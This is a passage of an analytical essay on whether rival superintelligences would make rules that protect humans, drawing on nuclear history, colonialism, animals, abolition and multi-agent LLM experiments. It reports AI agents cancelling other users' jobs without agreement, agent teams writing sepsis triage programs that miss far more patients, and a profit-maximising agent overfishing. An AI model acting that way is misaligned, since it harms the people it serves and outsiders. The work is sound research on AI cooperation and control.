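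One dilemma concerned an engine that served cosmic coordination but made trillions of simulated beings suffer. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen3 read the same description of what the host wanted and reached opposite conclusions. One kept the engine running to preserve coordination. The other, which reasons step by step before answering, decided that tolerating such suffering would destroy the basis for coordination. Most of the tests used only three runs, and the models may have been matching patterns in the text instead of reasoning about the host. Still, they disagreed even with a description of what the host wanted, which a superintelligence would not have.

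## What human history and nature suggest

No society of superintelligences has ever existed, so the closest evidence comes from human powers that have faced common dangers with no ruler above them, and from strong species that have lived alongside weak ones. The questions in each case are whether the powerful made rules for their own safety and what happened to those who had no say in them.

### Nuclear weapons

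States with nuclear weapons come closest to the seven steps. They have conflicting interests, nobody rules over them, and a war could ruin them all. Yet no state has used nuclear weapons in war since August 1945, although the world had nearly 70,000 of them at the height of the arms race in the 1980s.

Deterrence, the fear of retaliation, is the usual explanation for why the United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war, but they also made rules. In October 1962 they came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. On 20 June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct communications link, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*. Kennedy, in *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, called it a first step to reduce the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation". From 1972 the two countries also signed treaties that limited their arsenals.

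The treaties have not lasted. New START, the last limit on American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. The podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. That November, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", but they announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) points out that Reagan and Gorbachev signed the same sentence in 1985. Five nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, 52 days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

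The great powers have kept a rule against using the weapons for much longer than they have kept any limit on owning them. This is discouraging for superintelligences, which might need to ban even building some weapons.

Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo*, argues that deterrence cannot fully explain why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945. For about ten years the United States had a monopoly or an overwhelming advantage, and it later fought Vietnam and Iraq, neither of which could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. She thinks that luck and a slowly developing taboo both played a part. In the early 1950s American officials talked seriously about using nuclear weapons in Korea. By 1962 there was little such talk among top officials. The cause of something that did not happen is hard to isolate, and Tannenwald does not say that the taboo explains most of the non-use. Other scholars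 think that rich countries had lost interest in major wars.

If Tannenwald is right, a rule among the powerful protected some outsiders, but only from nuclear weapons. The United States still dropped conventional bombs on Vietnam equivalent to dozens of Hiroshima bombs. In the 1990s Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its soil in return for assurances about its borders, but Russia later invaded. The 2026 declaration did not mention that war, and it upheld the immunity of state officials in international courts.

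### Near misses and survivors

The rules and the fear of retaliation have sometimes nearly failed. On 27 October 1962, the Soviet submarine B-59 ran low on power and surfaced near Cuba among American warships. Searchlights blinded its captain, Valentin Savitsky, and aircraft fired past the conning tower. The National Security Archive (2022) reports that he thought war had begun and called for a dive and a nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer was blocking the narrow stairway, and Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the torpedo officer. Some details are uncertain because several accounts come from crew members who did not see the exchange, and Arkhipov avoided the subject of nuclear weapons in his only public recollection.

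On the night of 25 September 1983, a Soviet warning system showed five American missiles approaching. Protocol required the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, to report an attack at once, which would have left his superiors eight to ten minutes to retaliate. He told them it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. Six weeks later, a NATO exercise called Able Archer 83 rehearsed a nuclear attack, and there are signs that some Soviet forces went on high alert.

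*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) lists 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 in which nuclear weapons were nearly used. In 1980, a faulty computer chip made it look as if 2,200 Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. Bennett counts 13 close calls with accidental or unauthorised detonations, and 12 cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons or may have considered it. Lewis and colleagues conclude that individuals have several times prevented disaster by using their own judgement, often against protocol. They think the hotline between leaders gives a false sense of security, because leaders still distrust one another and may have only minutes to decide.

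Humanity has survived 81 years with nuclear weapons, but that record cannot reliably show how likely a war that kills everyone is, because nobody would be here to look back if one had happened. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom made this argument in 2010 about all events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disagrees and argues that humanity's survival is evidence that dangerous events are rare. If a researcher seeks out ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet, the fact that none of them died young is no evidence for the diet. But if the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence for it. Thomas argues that humanity's survival is like the second case. Only survivors can read the historical record, so it tends to understate how often dangerous events occur,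 but long survival also suggests that they are rare, and Thomas finds that the two effects cancel out. Many possible nuclear wars would have left survivors, so this bias is smaller for nuclear war than for events that kill everyone.

Even as ordinary evidence, 81 years is a short record.

| Chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of none in 81 years | Chance of none in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
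| 0.1% | 92% | 37% |
| 1% | 44% | 0.004% |
| 10% | 0.02% | Practically none |

The record is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 10 per cent, but it barely helps us tell 1 per cent from 0.1 per cent. The near misses add a little evidence. If each of the 13 incidents had carried a 25 per cent chance of war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would have been about 2 per cent. Either the typical near miss was less dangerous than it sounds, or we have been very lucky.

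Superintelligences would be in the same basic situation as the nuclear states, and they would probably make fewer mistakes with faulty chips. But Arkhipov helped because he judged the situation differently from his captain, and Petrov helped because he doubted his computer's warning. If every part of a superintelligence runs the same program, every part may make the same mistake, and it may have a second to decide instead of ten minutes. The nuclear taboo also took years to form, and it formed while arsenals were still far below their peak. Before any taboo forms among superintelligences, they might already have weapons that could kill them all.

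### The Berlin Conference

Between November 1884 and February 1885, fourteen states, most of them European and none African, met in Berlin to agree on rules for trade and territory in Africa. They declared free trade in the Congo basin and agreed that a power claiming a new stretch of African coast had to notify the others and keep real authority there. The conference made the division of the continent more orderly, though it drew few borders. Europeans controlled roughly a tenth of Africa before the rush began and about nine-tenths by 1914.

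For a time the powers avoided fighting one another over Africa. When British and French troops met at Fashoda in Sudan in 1898, their governments settled the matter by negotiation. Rivals could also act together against outsiders. In 1900 eight powers sent a joint force to put down the Boxer uprising in China, and within 15 years most of them were at war with one another. The Berlin agreement had allowed for keeping the Congo basin neutral in a European war, but the fighting spread to Africa in August 1914. In East Africa, about 100,000 African porters died in British service alone.

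The agreement's signatories also promised to watch over the survival of the native peoples and improve their condition, but they set up no means of enforcing this. In the Congo, King Leopold II of Belgium ran a private colony whose agents forced people to collect rubber, and millions may have died from violence, hunger and disease. The promise did little for the victims until campaigners who cared about them turned public opinion against Leopold. Belgium took the colony from him in 1908.

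Ethiopia did much better because it could fight. It destroyed an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, and Italy then recognised Ethiopia's independence, as the bargaining model of war would predict.

The Berlin powers wanted to avoid expensive clashes but didn't face ruin, so the case is weak evidence about whether the danger of self-destruction produces norms. It is better evidence about how outsiders fare when powers cooperate, though it may understate the danger to humans. The colonial powers wanted African labour as well as African land, while superintelligences might not need human labour. Most African countries also regained their independence within about 80 years, after the European empires had exhausted themselves in two world wars. Humans might never get such a chance against machines that kept improving.

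### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of a rule that protected people who had no part in negotiating it as much as those who did. It restricted chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Every member of the United Nations has since joined. The parties have phased out about 99 per cent of the substances it controls, and the ozone layer should return to its 1980 level over most of the world by around 2040.

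The problem was easier than a prisoner's dilemma. American officials estimated that cutting these chemicals would bring the United States benefits dozens of times greater than the cost, even if no other country joined in. Manufacturers could develop substitutes. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which made staying out unprofitable. Governments have done much less about carbon dioxide, which is harder to replace and does much of its harm to poorer countries and later generations.

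Cheating was also easy to detect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Any country could measure the gas because it had spread through the atmosphere, but a forbidden program in a sealed data centre would leave no such trace.

The people who negotiated protections for the ozone layer were also as vulnerable to skin damage from ultraviolet light as everyone else, and they needed the same crops. AIs would have neither of these reasons to protect it.

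### Animals

Dutch sailors landed on Mauritius in 1598, and within about a century the dodo was extinct, though nobody had set out to exterminate it. The sailors ate some of the birds, but the rats, pigs and monkeys that came with the ships probably did more damage by eating the eggs.

Optimists can point out that such disasters are unusual. Humans cooperate with a few species, avoid some others and ignore nearly all the rest, including most plankton. If superintelligences found us equally uninteresting, they might leave us alone. But many ignored species are safe because humans have had little use for their habitats, whereas an AI could use the land humans live on for solar panels and data centres.

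Animals that humans find useful have become very numerous, but this has not been good for most of them. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens. Estimates for farmed fish range from under 80 billion to over 170 billion.

Animals have gained some legal protection without any bargaining power. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and the European Union banned the barren battery cage for hens in 2012. These laws came from human sympathy, and they leave out animals that would be inconvenient to protect. For example, the American government does not apply its humane slaughter law to chickens.

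Whaling is a more direct test, because rival states made rules about whales for their own benefit. In 1946 they signed a convention to preserve whale stocks so that the industry could continue. They kept overhunting, and the Soviet Union secretly killed about 180,000 more whales than it reported. In 1982 the members voted to suspend commercial whaling. Whales had become scarcer by then, but many people had also come to care about them, and several of the governments that voted for the ban had no whaling industry to protect.

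The comparison with animals is too gloomy in one respect, because AIs would not want to eat us. The extinction of the dodo is a better warning than the farming of chickens. The comparison may also be too hopeful. Humans evolved to care for helpless young and can extend that feeling to a calf or a whale, but a superintelligence may have no such feeling.

### Humans who serve ants

Even a superintelligence that wanted to protect humans would have to decide what that meant. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines that ants had somehow made humans serve them. Seven short "memoirs" by these humans describe different versions of success.

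| What the humans do for the ants | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Build bridges and spear anteaters, without studying the world | Disease destroys many colonies and the humans don't know why |
| Seek the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside colonies |
| Study in their free time, but act only as before | They identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it |
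| Give the ants information and nothing else | They cannot explain infection to an ant |
| Take only actions that ants could recognise | They lead sick ants away but may not use a fungicide |
| Do anything except change the ants' way of life | They take over other planets to defend the ants, who can never leave Earth |
| Work out what ants would want if they understood more | A council decides to send some ants into space at nearly the speed of light |

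The ants could not have foreseen the anteater farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards. Conitzer finds no completely satisfactory version and concludes that many current ideas for controlling AI would not work on an AI as far above us as we are above ants. If objective moral facts exist, such an AI might discover them and act well without instructions, but Conitzer leaves open whether they do.

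The last memoir is the most relevant to a world of several superintelligences. Its humans hold rival theories about what ants want and have an institution for settling their disagreements. They have norms and sincerely care about outsiders, but it is still unclear whether the ants are better off, because no ant can take part in the discussion.

Conitzer acknowledges that ants did not create humans and that AI might surpass us by much less than we surpass ants, though he sees little reason to be confident that the gap will be so small. If it is, people could still usefully weigh in on decisions, with effort and help. Humans can also refuse things they do not fully understand. A person doesn't need to know relativity to decline a seat on a spaceship, so a rule that AIs must ask first would prevent the last outcome. The rule wouldn't help with the fungus if nobody could understand what the AI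 was offering.

### Bees and other useful species

Mutualism is a relationship between two species that benefits both. About three-quarters of the world's leading food crops depend at least partly on animals for pollination, much of it by bees. Humans could easily kill most bees, but instead people keep around 100 million hives, and in 2018 the European Union banned the outdoor use of three pesticides that harm bees.

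A strong species can hold back from easy prey. In Ethiopia, wolves walk among gelada monkeys without attacking their young, probably because they catch more rodents when the monkeys are around. Researchers once saw a wolf seize a baby gelada, but the adults forced it to drop the infant and drove it away. Wolves that attack the young therefore risk losing the better hunting they get near the monkeys.

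Being useful gives only limited protection. American beekeepers have often lost 40 per cent or more of their colonies in a year and replaced them by splitting the survivors, so the number of hives can hold steady while many bees die. Wild species have fared worse. The rusty patched bumblebee had disappeared from nearly 90 per cent of its range before the United States listed it as endangered in 2017.

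Animals can also stop being useful to humans. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915. Cars and tractors took over their work, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left. Growers have begun planting almond trees that need fewer bees, and AIs could come to need fewer humans in the same way.

### The abolition of slavery

The abolition of slavery is the strongest case against this pessimism. Over about 350 years, ships carried some 12.5 million enslaved Africans towards the Americas. Britain was one of the largest traders, but it banned the trade in 1807, and in 1833 it passed a law to end slavery in most of its empire. Powerful people gave up something profitable for the sake of people who had no vote and whom the law treated as property.

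Historians disagree about how far self-interest explains Britain's ban on the slave trade. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that the Caribbean sugar colonies were in decline and that British industry no longer needed them. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the slave economy was still growing when Parliament banned the trade. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that the campaign against the slave trade cost Britain nearly 2 per cent of its national income a year for 60 years and killed about 5,000 British people. If they are right, self-interest cannot be the main explanation, although it played some part. Once British planters could no longer buy slaves, for instance, they had a reason to want their foreign competitors cut off too.

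Enslaved people also had more power than the word "outsider" suggests. They overthrew slavery in Haiti in a revolution that began in 1791. In Jamaica, tens of thousands rebelled in 1831–32, which helped persuade the British Parliament that slavery could not last. The final settlement still favoured the strong, because the government paid slave owners £20 million in compensation and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved.

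Competition between powers mostly slowed abolition. A state that gave up the slave trade could expect its rivals to take over the business. Britain overcame this partly because it had the strongest navy in the world, which seized slave ships and in 1850 entered Brazilian ports to stop the trade there. The pressure for change came from a moral movement inside a dominant power, not from a balance among equals. Other powers later used the cause for their own purposes, and the Berlin Conference cited the suppression of slavery while setting rules for colonizing Africa.

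Abolition shows that the strong can extend their norms to others even at a real loss to themselves, which a theory based only on mutual advantage would not predict. A society of superintelligences might do the same if some of its members cared about humans or could come to care. But while British readers could imagine themselves in the place of Olaudah Equiano, who described his enslavement in a best-selling autobiography in 1789, an AI might understand a human's appeal and feel nothing in response. Moral change was also slow. Slavery had existed for thousands of years before the abolition movement began, and humans might not survive if they had to wait even a few decades.

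## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Humans and animals differ from AIs in many ways, so history can only suggest how AIs would behave. Since 2024, researchers have tested AI agents directly by putting groups of them in situations where selfish or careless behaviour harms everyone in the group. Most of these agents are language models that read a description of their situation and reply with an action or a message. Researchers can repeat an experiment many times and change one thing at a time, which they can't do with historical events such as the Cuban missile crisis.

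### A lake that can run out

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The catches then become public, the agents talk, and the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses for good. The agents can keep the lake full by catching 10 tons each per month. If each catches 12, the lake is empty in the third month. Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

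Each model had 15 runs, five in each version, and a run succeeded if the resource lasted 12 months. GPT-4o succeeded in 8 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 7 and GPT-4 Turbo in 6. Most of the weaker models took nearly everything in the first month, so each agent ended up with about 20 tons when it could have had 120 with restraint. Overuse rose by 22 per cent when Piatti and colleagues removed the monthly discussion for the four most successful models.

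Many of the failures look like mistakes in reasoning. The better a model was at choosing a safe catch when tested alone, the longer its groups survived. In another test, average survival rose by four months when the researchers added a note to each agent's memory saying that stocks would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. They based the note on universalisation, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same, which *Morality as Cooperation Part II* predicts selfish agents will discover for themselves. But the note also told the agents the safe amount, so they may have needed the number more than the moral idea, and a superintelligence could easily work out the number.

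Cooperation was less stable when one agent did not share the others' aims. The researchers gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle on a way of fishing, then added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. Successful runs fell from 8 to 5. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a large catch at first but reduced it after the others objected.

Two later studies largely reproduced the original results. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, found that large models could sustain the fishery with or without the note, while small ones failed without it. When they mixed DeepSeek-V3, which did well, with GPT-4o-mini, which did badly by itself, the stronger model could lead the weaker one to behave like it. They used only three to five runs per setting. The other replication, *[Re] Cooperate or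 Collapse*, also found that larger models do better.

GovSim is a fair test of whether agents can avoid exhausting a shared resource, but it has no outsiders. The only agents on its simulated river are factory owners, with none of the people who would live downstream of a real one.

### Cooperation over generations

The agents in GovSim deal with the same partners every month. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, made cooperation harder by ensuring that no two agents met twice. In each of 12 rounds, 12 agents form pairs, and one agent in each pair can give some of its points to the other, which receives twice the amount given. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each agent does best by keeping its points, but all would end up with more if all gave. Because no two agents meet again, an agent can gain from giving only through its reputation. The giver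 can see how generous the recipient was in the previous round, how generous the recipient's partner in that round had been in the round before, and so on for up to three steps.

After each game, the six richest agents stay and six new ones replace the rest. The new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each run lasts ten generations, and there were five runs for each of three models.

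Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more generous in three of their five runs. GPT-4o groups became slightly less generous in all five, and in several Gemini 1.5 Flash groups cooperation increased for a while and then broke down. Small differences at the start may have had a large effect. In the three successful Claude runs, the first generation gave away at least 50 per cent of its points on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Five runs are too few to establish that cooperation depends on a threshold of initial generosity, but a threshold would make sense because generosity benefits an agent only if enough others are generous too.

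In a second version, an agent could spend some of its points to destroy twice as many of its partner's. Groups of Claude agents became even richer, although they punished their partners in only 0.06 per cent of encounters. Gemini agents punished in 14 per cent and ended up much poorer. Superintelligences that policed one another could also make themselves poorer by punishing too often.

Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out another explanation for Claude's success. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read. Groups may therefore have become more generous because of how the model rewrites instructions, rather than because generous agents did better. They also warned that cooperation between agents is not always good for humans, since the agents of rival firms might use it to fix prices.

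An experiment with a newer model shows how to separate drift from selection. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had groups of 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solve arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their written instructions. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with an altered copy of a successful agent's instructions. The researchers did ten runs under each of three sets of rules.

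| Rules | Accuracy in first round | Accuracy in last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% |
| Same pay for any answer, but agents pay for each piece of text they write | 37% | 10% |
| No payments, with agents replaced at random | 38% | 67% |

The rise in the third row could be chance, but it suggests that rewriting instructions can change behaviour even without competition. In the second row, competition made the agents much worse at their job. Agents that wrote less kept more money but made more mistakes, because models usually do arithmetic better when they write out their working. No agent planned this, since none knew the payment rules or received any feedback.

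Vallstrom expects competition to push evolving AIs towards cooperation. In this market, competition pushed the agents towards whatever kept them solvent, and anyone who needed a correct answer was outside the group.

### Conventions without a leader

Agents may also need to agree on one of several rules that would all work, such as which side of the road to drive on. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with groups of 24 agents. In each round, two random agents each choose one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five rounds and isn't told it belongs to a group.

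For each of the four models tested, the whole group came to use a single letter. Three of the models did so within about 15 rounds per agent, and groups of up to 200 also reached agreement. Rivals can therefore settle on one of many equilibria without anyone in charge, at least when they have no reason to disagree. It made no difference to the agents which letter won, but it would matter a great deal to A and B which of them had to give up more weapons.

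Chance alone did not determine which letter won. When the researchers offered only the letters Q and M, agents with no history were about equally likely to choose either, but most groups settled on the same letter. A follow-up study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), found that the result becomes more predictable as groups grow. It also found that, for one pair of words, individual Llama agents preferred one word but groups of six or more tended towards the other. Testing a single agent may therefore reveal little about the rules a group will adopt. The rules adopted by a handful of superintelligences might be even harder to predict, because chance affects small groups more.

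Flint Ashery and colleagues also tried to overturn conventions. Once every agent used the same letter, they added agents that always used the other one. With Llama 3, a single agent in a group of 48 could be enough to overturn a weak convention, while with Llama 2, overturning a strong one took about 16 agents out of 24. A few AIs that never changed their own behavior might therefore lead all the others to protect humans, or to stop protecting them. Either change is less likely when agents have something to lose by switching, as an AI would if the new convention required it to give up land or energy.

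### One agent for everyone, or one each

The models in the early experiments are well out of date. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested five newer ones, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, in situations closer to ordinary work. In each scenario, several people want different things from a shared resource, such as a budget or a calendar. Either a single agent, the coordinator, acts for all of them, or each person has a separate agent and the agents can message one another. The researchers used 77 scenarios in four settings and usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario.

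Coordinators did better than teams in every setting. The table gives results for two models in three of the settings, with Opus 5 first and Sonnet 5 second. The first two rows show the value of the work completed as a share of the maximum possible value, and the third shows how often the agents successfully handled an urgent patient's case.

| Setting | Coordinator | Team | Team after the most effective changes |
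|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% | Better than the coordinator in groups of 4 or 8 |
| Programmers sharing a release deadline | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% | 97%, 97% |
| Patients sharing a clinic's calendar | 84.3%, 74.2% | 70.5%, 65.3% | 95.3%, 91.8% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and the researchers checked whether the booking respected one user's particular request. Coordinators respected it about twice as often as teams. In the teams, a member almost always sent the request to the agent that made the booking, but that agent often booked before the message arrived. When the software blocked bookings until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams got the request right in 73 per cent of the runs that had previously failed, compared with 46 per cent when those runs were repeated without the block.

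Many of these failures came from inaction, not greed. As the number of researchers sharing the budget rose from 4 to 16, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Communication did not always help. In the clinic, where all agents could read shared notes about patients, teams that could not send messages did at least as well as teams that could for four of the five models.

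GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank another user's jobs without agreement about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually achieved more in total, because the work the agents sacrificed was often less valuable. A rule that is good for the group can therefore be bad for some of its members.

The coordinator resembles a small singleton, and its results support Bostrom's worry about worlds with many independent powers. But teams caught up with the coordinator when they were given a lead agent, which moves them some way towards a singleton, or when every agent was given the same clear rule. In the release setting, Opus 5 agents that knew which jobs mattered most did about as well without a lead as with one. In the clinic, teams told to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from any caller did better than the coordinator.

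These agents followed good rules even though no one enforced them. But the researchers wrote the rules, and the agents had little reason to break them. Paliskara and colleagues also note that a lead may not be available where agents from different owners happen to meet, as superintelligences might.

The clinic comes closest to including an outsider. It is fully booked, so an urgent patient can get an appointment only if a routine patient loses theirs. The main score counts a case as successful only if the displaced patient also gets a new appointment. But the agents were told to serve patients, so their success does not show that agents making rules for their own benefit would look after anyone they displaced.

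### When safety is nobody's job

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer test of what happens to outsiders. It compared single agents with teams of nine agents, one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model, which Anthropic had already trained to behave well. The people who could be harmed were not on the team.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, sending one home costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions asked the agents to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. They could not do both, so they had to choose between saving lives and saving money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first target meant catching at least 27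 of them. Treating only those 27 would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

Teams tended to save money. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs, or 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but only 1 to 5 points for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1.

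A second task gave the opposite ranking. Agents wrote a program to recommend 50 news articles out of 90, half of which were misinformation. False articles tended to attract more readers. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did only 3 points worse than a single agent, while the other models' teams did 12 to 17 points worse, or six to nine more false articles among the 50. Greater capability did not reliably make teams safer or more dangerous.

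The researchers blame diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to one another. They had another model read the records of each run. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it once they had noticed. These three differences accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. In the news task, the same differences consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

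The researchers had agents review one another's work, sometimes with instructions to look for safety problems, and gave the team a group chat, but these obvious remedies did not work reliably. Teams did best when the manager wrote down what the whole system had to achieve for safety and made one programmer responsible for it, with the authority to change anyone's work. In the sepsis task, these teams matched single agents with every model. In the news task, they nearly matched single agents with four of the five models, while Opus 4.6 teams remained 8 points behind.

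A similar remedy worked in a third task, in which teams of 11 or 12 agents wrote business proposals for clients, some of whom wanted help with predatory lending or evading sanctions. Teams of Opus 4.1 agents with an independent ethics lead wrote more ethical proposals than a single agent did.

The safety lead ran the same model as its teammates, so it probably cared about patients no more than they did. But unlike its teammates, it was responsible for the patients and had the power to act. A society of superintelligences could fail humans in the same way even if every member valued human life, because each might assume that another was checking whether a new factory would poison the air. They could miss dangers to themselves for the same reason. For example, ten superintelligences might each watch their own laboratories carefully while nobody watched for the laboratories' combined effect.

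However, the members of these teams worked for the same employer towards the same goals, not as rivals, and faced no threat if they ignored the patients. The experiment shows that concern for outsiders can disappear when work is divided, but not whether agents that began without such concern would develop it.

### A rule for the worst off

Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, built concern for others into their agents. They worried that norms among purely self-interested agents may lead to some members being exploited for the benefit of others. Their agents are simple programs, not language models, and learn by trial and error which actions earn rewards.

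Four agents gather berries, lose health over time, and die if their health runs out. In one version of the experiment, each agent has its own garden plot, and some plots grow more berries than others. An agent can eat its berries or throw them to another agent. The researchers gave some groups an extra rule based on Rawls's principle of making the worst-off member as well off as possible. Agents in these groups earned 0.4 points for improving the worst-off agent's position, and lost 0.4 if they could have done so but didn't. The researchers counted a behaviour as a norm once 90 per cent of the agents had adopted it.

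| Average over 2,000 test runs | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being of the worst-off agent | 7.2 | 10.8 |
| Total well-being | 51.5 | 59.8 |
| Inequality (0 is perfect equality) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Steps survived, out of 50 | 47.4 | 48.2 |

Groups with the rule more often developed norms of sharing, such as throwing berries to a neighbour in poor condition when healthy and well supplied. The worst-off agent became much better off, and the group as a whole gained. However, agents without the rule also earned 0.5 points whenever they threw a berry to someone, so the comparison does not show how badly purely selfish agents would have treated one another. Groups with and without the rule lasted almost equally long, so the rule did little for their survival.

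The worst-off agent was also a member of the group. The rule rewards an agent for helping whoever has the lowest well-being score on a list. Suppose three agents on the list score 10, 8 and 6, and a fourth creature, not on the list, scores 1. An agent earns a reward for helping the one with 6 but not for helping the one with 1. The designers could protect the fourth creature by adding it to the list, but superintelligences writing their own list would need a reason to add humans.

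Even rules that include humans may not ensure equal treatment. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between items, such as products, when a person had described one and an AI had described the other. The models chose the item with the AI's description more often than a small group of human judges did. If AIs agreed to trade with whoever made the best offer, a bias like this could put humans at a disadvantage without any rule against them. The models were judging text, though, so their choices may reflect a preference for a style of writing rather than loyalty to other AIs.

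### Agents with nothing to lose

Language models learn from human writing, which includes many discussions of overfishing and textbooks on game theory. Barrie and Törnberg objected that the agents in the letter-matching game might have recognised it and acted out the expected result. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that every model they asked described the game as one against a single partner, not within a group. If the agents had been following a script for reaching agreement, a stubborn minority could not have overturned the agreement later.

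This is a good defence of the letter game, because no published source specifies which letter should win. It is a weaker defence of the fishing and giving experiments, where the training data contain the cooperative answer. Flint Ashery and colleagues mention informal trials with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Most models produced explanations that attributed their choices to published research. Companies also train language models to be helpful and considerate, so kindness in an experiment may reflect that training rather than the advantages of cooperation. The berry gatherers had no human text to imitate, but their designers rewarded them for sharing.

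None of the agents is a superintelligence either. Superintelligences would not empty a lake through miscalculation, so the failures in GovSim may understate how well they would cooperate. But the sepsis results are a reason not to assume that more capable agents will always do better in groups.

The largest difference is that the agents had nothing at stake. When the lake collapsed, the simulation ended and the same model could be used for the next run. Telling an agent to maximise its points may not give it anything like a wish to survive. No agent had a weapon that could permanently remove a rival, so the experiments also do not test whether agreements would hold under the threat of a first strike.

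A change to GovSim could test part of the argument more directly. Suppose a village needs 5 tons of fish a month but has no boats and no voice in the agents' discussions. The five agents could feed it and keep the lake full by catching 9 tons each instead of 10. Researchers could compare how the agents behave when the lake can collapse and when it refills every month regardless of what they catch. If they left the village as much fish in both cases, the shared danger would not explain their kindness. If they caught 10 tons each and agreed to keep the villagers away from the lake, their norm would preserve the fishery but starve the village.

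## Pricing algorithms that cooperate at buyers' expense

Unlike the agents in these experiments, software that sets prices handles real money. By 2015, more than a third of the vendors in a sample of best-selling Amazon products had automated their pricing. If rival programs learn to keep prices high, sellers profit at buyers' expense. Economists call this collusion, or tacit collusion when the sellers never discuss it. It is the clearest real case of machines that may follow a cooperative rule among themselves while harming outsiders.

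### How a price war keeps prices high

Suppose A and B sell similar products that cost $1 each to make. Every round there are 100 possible customers, and some buy nothing if prices are too high. If each seller sets the price that earns it the most that round, given the other's price, both charge about $1.47 and earn about $22 each. A single owner of both products would charge $1.92 and earn about $34 from each.

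A and B have both arrived at $1.78. The table shows what happens if A cuts its price for one round. The demand formula and B's first response come from a simulation in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). The size of A's cut and the steps of the recovery are illustrative.

| Round | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit | Customers who buy |
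|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.78 | $1.78 | $32.3 | $32.3 | 83 |
| 1 | $1.60 | $1.78 | $35.5 | $22.5 | 88 |
| 2 | $1.54 | $1.54 | $25.0 | $25.0 | 93 |
| 3 | $1.60 | $1.60 | $27.2 | $27.2 | 91 |
| 4 | $1.66 | $1.66 | $29.2 | $29.2 | 89 |
| 5 | $1.72 | $1.72 | $31.0 | $31.0 | 86 |
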